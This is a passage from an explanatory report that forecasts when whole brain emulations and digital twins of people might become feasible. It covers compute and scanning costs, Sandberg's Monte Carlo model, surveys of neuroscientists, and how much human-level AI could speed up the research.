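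Rental prices have gone up too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 prices had risen 40% by the spring of 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, the provider Runpod raised its price from $3.29 to $3.99 an hour between August and October. Cheaper offers exist. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 an hour for a group of chips that includes the H100 but also older and weaker ones. At $4 an hour, the central date moves from 2040 to about 2042.

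The central estimate assumes that the program deletes half of the synapses. A copy of a particular person would keep them all, which would at least double the running cost and delay the date by about two years. However, according to the memo, an emulation might run at up to five times human speed, which would lower the cost of an hour's thinking to $8,000 and bring the date forward to 2036.

The $200 target suits an employer. Someone who wanted to live as an emulation full time on $50,000 a year could pay only $5.70 an hour, and the same calculation gives a date of 2049 for that price. A laboratory could already afford the compute to run the first emulation for an afternoon, so the date of a first emulation depends on when the necessary data becomes available.

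*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost of mapping a brain's wiring will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would make a human brain map cost $86 billion. Between the first worm map in 1986 and recent maps of small animals, the cost fell by about 13% a year. At that rate, it would fall from about $100 today to $1 in the late 2050s. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to more than halve every year. Automated proofreading is a good reason to expect a faster fall, but mammal neurons currently cost much more than $100 each to map.

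### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

The most explicit attempt to combine the conditions is by Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain input at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result comes up. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, drawing these inputs for each:

- Detail: a level of biological detail, usually close to the roadmap's electrophysiology level, which sets the computing requirement.
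- Budget: between $1 million and $1 billion for hardware, with $1 million to $10 million as likely as $100 million to $1 billion.
- Computing prices: an S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of historical data, so that progress eventually levels off.
- Start of serious research: some time in the next 30 years.
- Scanning: success about ten years after that start, with a standard deviation of ten years.
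- Neuroscience: the knowledge to turn a scan into a working model, also counted from the start of research but with a standard deviation of 30 years.

An emulation arrives once the hardware, the scanning and the neuroscience are all ready. If a scenario had scanning in 2036, affordable hardware in 2049 and the neuroscience in 2058, the emulation would arrive in 2058.

The median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of scenarios in which hardware never became good enough.

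Hardware arrived last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg pointed out that the order affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, so everyone can see that human emulation is coming. If neuroscience is last, the field might seem stuck for decades and then succeed when computing is already cheap enough to run huge numbers of copies.

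The result depended heavily on the hardware curve. An older set of price data gave a median of 2059, although 51% of those scenarios never succeeded. A plain exponential curve gave 2115, because it followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

Hardware would probably matter less if he ran the model again today. A moderately detailed emulation that updates synapses only when spikes arrive needs roughly 30,000 times less computing than the roadmap allowed for the electrophysiology level. With that lower figure, scanning or neuroscience would usually be the last requirement met, and many of the late dates would move earlier. But the model has no budget limit for scanning and includes no time for checking that the copy resembles the person.

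### Other published dates

Schons expects a well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, in three to eight years. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human one in the late 2040s. He bases these dates on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology, but he calls them optimistic and says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. The Allen Institute also says a human emulation is probably a few decades away, but its estimate isn't independent, because one of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report that Schons led.

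Neuroscientists in general expect a longer wait. The survey *What are memories made of?* asked them when somebody would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. The median answers were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for the human. The median respondent was 10% confident of a human emulation by 2075 and 90% confident of one by 2200. The distant dates are coarse because respondents chose from a list with nothing between 2095 and 2125.

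Their date for the worm is more than ten years later than Schons's date for a fly or a fish, which have hundreds of times as many neurons. The two dates may still be consistent, because the animal with the smallest brain need not be emulated first. A crawling worm bends so much that researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons at once.

The earliest date comes from an engineering plan proposed in 2023 by a researcher known as davidad, which might produce human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of the plan with Sandberg and others, mentions figures of 15 years and about $500 billion. One participant saw a 70% chance that the proteins in neurons' membranes would hold the project up, because nobody could yet label enough kinds of them. The 2040 date is therefore a judgement about what might be possible with funding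 that nobody has offered.

| Forecast | How it was made | Whose brain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Random draws from his own guesses | One scanned person, with no test of personality | 2064 (half of dates between 2053 and 2080) |
| *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* | Engineering plan with unlimited funding | A particular person | Before 2040 |
| *What are memories made of?* | Survey of neuroscientists | At least one human | 2125 (2075 to 2200) |
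| Schons | Expert conversations and trends | Generic, built from many brains | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* | Adding up laboratory steps | A particular person | At least about a year after human-level AI |

Schons's estimate of the late 2040s is for emulating a generic brain. He considers a faithful transfer of one person's identity much more speculative. According to the memo, he also seems to have in mind a brain whose synapses stay fixed. His estimate is therefore best treated as the earliest date to expect a copy of a particular person, unless AI changes the pace of the research.

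### Whether human-level AI would shorten the wait

It might change it a great deal. Some forecasters expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers as early as 2027, and much of the work on emulation is the kind such an AI could do. The participants in the davidad discussion ranked the steps by how soon AI could speed them up:

1. Tracing neurons through images, which AI already does.
2. Working out a brain's activity from its wiring.
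3. Choosing where a microscope should look, to get more information from each exposure.
4. Designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare tissue.
5. Manufacturing thousands of microscopes and keeping them running.

They also thought AI would struggle to recognise what a failed model was missing. When a simulation disagrees with an experiment, the fault may be in the code, the scan or the experiment. AI assistants could check all of these at once. But the cause might instead be a biological process that nobody thought to measure, and rechecking the existing data wouldn't reveal it.

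The memo's author asks how long an emulation would take if AI removed every delay except the physical ones. Three stages remain, mostly one after another:

- Learning rules: 3 to 12 months, because researchers have to wait for lab-grown neurons to mature and need at least one more batch to check the rules they derive from the first.
- Mouse tests: 2 to 4 months to scan a mouse's brain, emulate it and compare the two animals' behaviour.
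- Human scan: 2 to 4 months, with enough microscopes working in parallel.

That comes to between 7 and 20 months, with around $10 billion of equipment. The author thinks six months is just possible if everything works the first time, but expects it to take more than a year.

Schons doubts that AI's gains would multiply across the whole process. He describes dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by chemistry rather than by thinking. Laboratory skills take years of hands-on practice, the equipment is expensive, and work on human brain tissue raises ethical questions.

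The physical steps limit how much AI can shorten a research programme. Suppose a programme would take 20 years, with 15 years of analysis and design and 5 years of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis and design ten times as fast, the programme takes 6.5 years. Making them a hundred times as fast saves only another 16 months, because the laboratory work still takes 5 years.

AI could shorten the laboratory work as well. Four times as many microscopes would cut a one-year scan to three months, although the chemical preparation would still take several weeks. Choosing experiments better would reduce the number needed, and accurate simulations of molecules might replace some of them. Other delays are harder to avoid, such as keeping the original mouse's littermates for three months to test whether the emulation still learns as they do at that point, even if a fast computer can simulate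 those months sooner.

The number of failed attempts probably affects the date most. According to the memo, two months is an optimistic estimate for one round of building, testing and correcting. Ten failed rounds would then take 20 months, and thirty would take five years. Nobody can estimate the number of failures until someone tries this on a mouse.

Schons and the memo disagree less than the two-decade gap between their dates suggests, because they assume different kinds of AI. Schons considered how much the kind of AI progress familiar in early 2026 would speed up the field. The memo assumes superintelligent AI that could also run the factories and laboratories. If such AI arrives around 2030, human emulation in the 2030s is plausible, though Schons's objections are reasons to expect it to take several more years of work rather than one.

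Someone would also have to want to build an emulation. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and according to the memo, purpose-built AI will do almost any job better and more cheaply than an emulated person. The remaining reason to build an emulation would be to have a particular person, and that is the hardest kind to make.

### Digital twins

The date for digital twins depends on how closely a twin has to match the person, because computing isn't the limit. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on language model tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that pace, an elaborate twin that costs $10 an answer would cost 10 cents an answer in two or three years, but its answers would be no more like the person's.

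A twin that answers survey questions on familiar subjects has existed since Park and colleagues' first study in 2024. Anyone can have one by doing a two-hour interview and filling out some questionnaires.

Predicting someone's choices on new subjects, or what they do when money is at stake, is a harder standard to meet, and newer language models have improved results too little to extrapolate a trend. Progress may depend more on collecting better data, such as records of what people do, which a group could start now. Collecting the data would take a few months and retests a few more, so the earliest date is late 2027. The evidence doesn't support a latest date, because nobody knows whether better data will be enough.

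The date for a twin that has to change as the person changes depends on how long it takes to test. A five-year comparison that starts in 2027 can't finish before 2032, however good the model is. There is no date for reproducing memories that the person never recorded or told anyone.

The data date for a twin can also be a deadline. After a person dies, their family can still gather letters and messages, but nobody can interview the person, ask them to correct the twin or measure how consistently they answer questions. An emulation has a similar deadline because someone must preserve the brain soon after death, though the scan could come decades later.

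### The dates together

In the emulation rows of the table below, "with human-level AI" means assuming that AI can run most of the research by about 2030 and that one to ten years of laboratory work follow. Emulating a particular person adds a few more years for tests of memory and continued learning. Without such AI, the range for a generic brain is Schons's, including his margin of error. The range for a particular person runs from Sandberg's lower quartile to the year by which the median neuroscientist was 90% confident it would be possible.

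| Target | Compute | Data | Validation | Date range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin that answers familiar survey questions | Affordable now | Two-hour interview and questionnaires | Retest after two weeks | Available since 2024 |
| Twin that predicts choices on new subjects | Affordable now | Messages and records of behaviour | Several months of tests | Late 2027 at the earliest, with no known latest date |
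| Twin that changes as the person does | Affordable now | Regular updates for years | About five years of comparison | 2032 at the earliest, with no known latest date |
| Emulation of a generic human brain | Affordable for a laboratory now; $200 an hour in about 2040 | Human wiring map, with activity and learning rules from many brains | A working mouse emulation first | 2030s with human-level AI; otherwise late 2040s to late 2090s |
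| Emulation of a particular person | Affordable for a laboratory now; $200 an hour in about 2042 | Detailed scan of that person's brain, learning rules and measurements of the body | Tests of memory, personality and learning, against answers collected in life | Mid-2030s at the earliest with human-level AI; otherwise 2053 to 2200 |
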